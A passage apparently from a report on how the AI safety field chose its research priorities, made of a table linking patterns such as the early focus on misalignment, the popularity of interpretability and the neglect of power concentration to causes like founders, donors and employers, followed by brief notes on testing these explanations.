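| Misalignment came long before power concentration | Founders' priorities, and early pessimism about steering AI | The founders ranked the two risks before AI safety had large donors, and insiders later led the change |
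| Interpretability is unusually popular | Employers, along with technical training | Papers multiplied with few grants for the topic, while companies supplied models and tools |
| Researchers test models far more than they study people | Training, cost and conference incentives | Researchers in every discipline want to do more human studies than they do |
| Safety papers rarely mention race or discrimination | The boundary with AI ethics, which donors reinforce | Ethics researchers have a similar make-up by gender and region but study these harms |
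| Models' values lean Western | Training data and methods | Chinese models lean towards American values too |
| Insiders overestimate the danger of AI takeover | Selection by belief, if they do overestimate it | People who reject the argument seldom join |
| Few researchers study dependence on foreign AI | Regional membership | African researchers raised the problem, and most others live where the suppliers are |

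Donors may have played a larger part in the neglect of power concentration than the table suggests. The founders' early ranking explains why the field started with misalignment, but not why so little funding had gone to power concentration by 2025, when donors had plenty of money and the founders' theories were in decline. Many grantmakers may simply have shared the founders' view. Records of rejected proposals would help show whether grantmakers turned down work on the subject or hardly anyone applied.

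The explanation for dependence on foreign AI is also uncertain because it rests mainly on one African research agenda. A donor could test it by offering researchers in Nairobi and San Francisco the same grants, with no set topic, and seeing whether they propose different problems.
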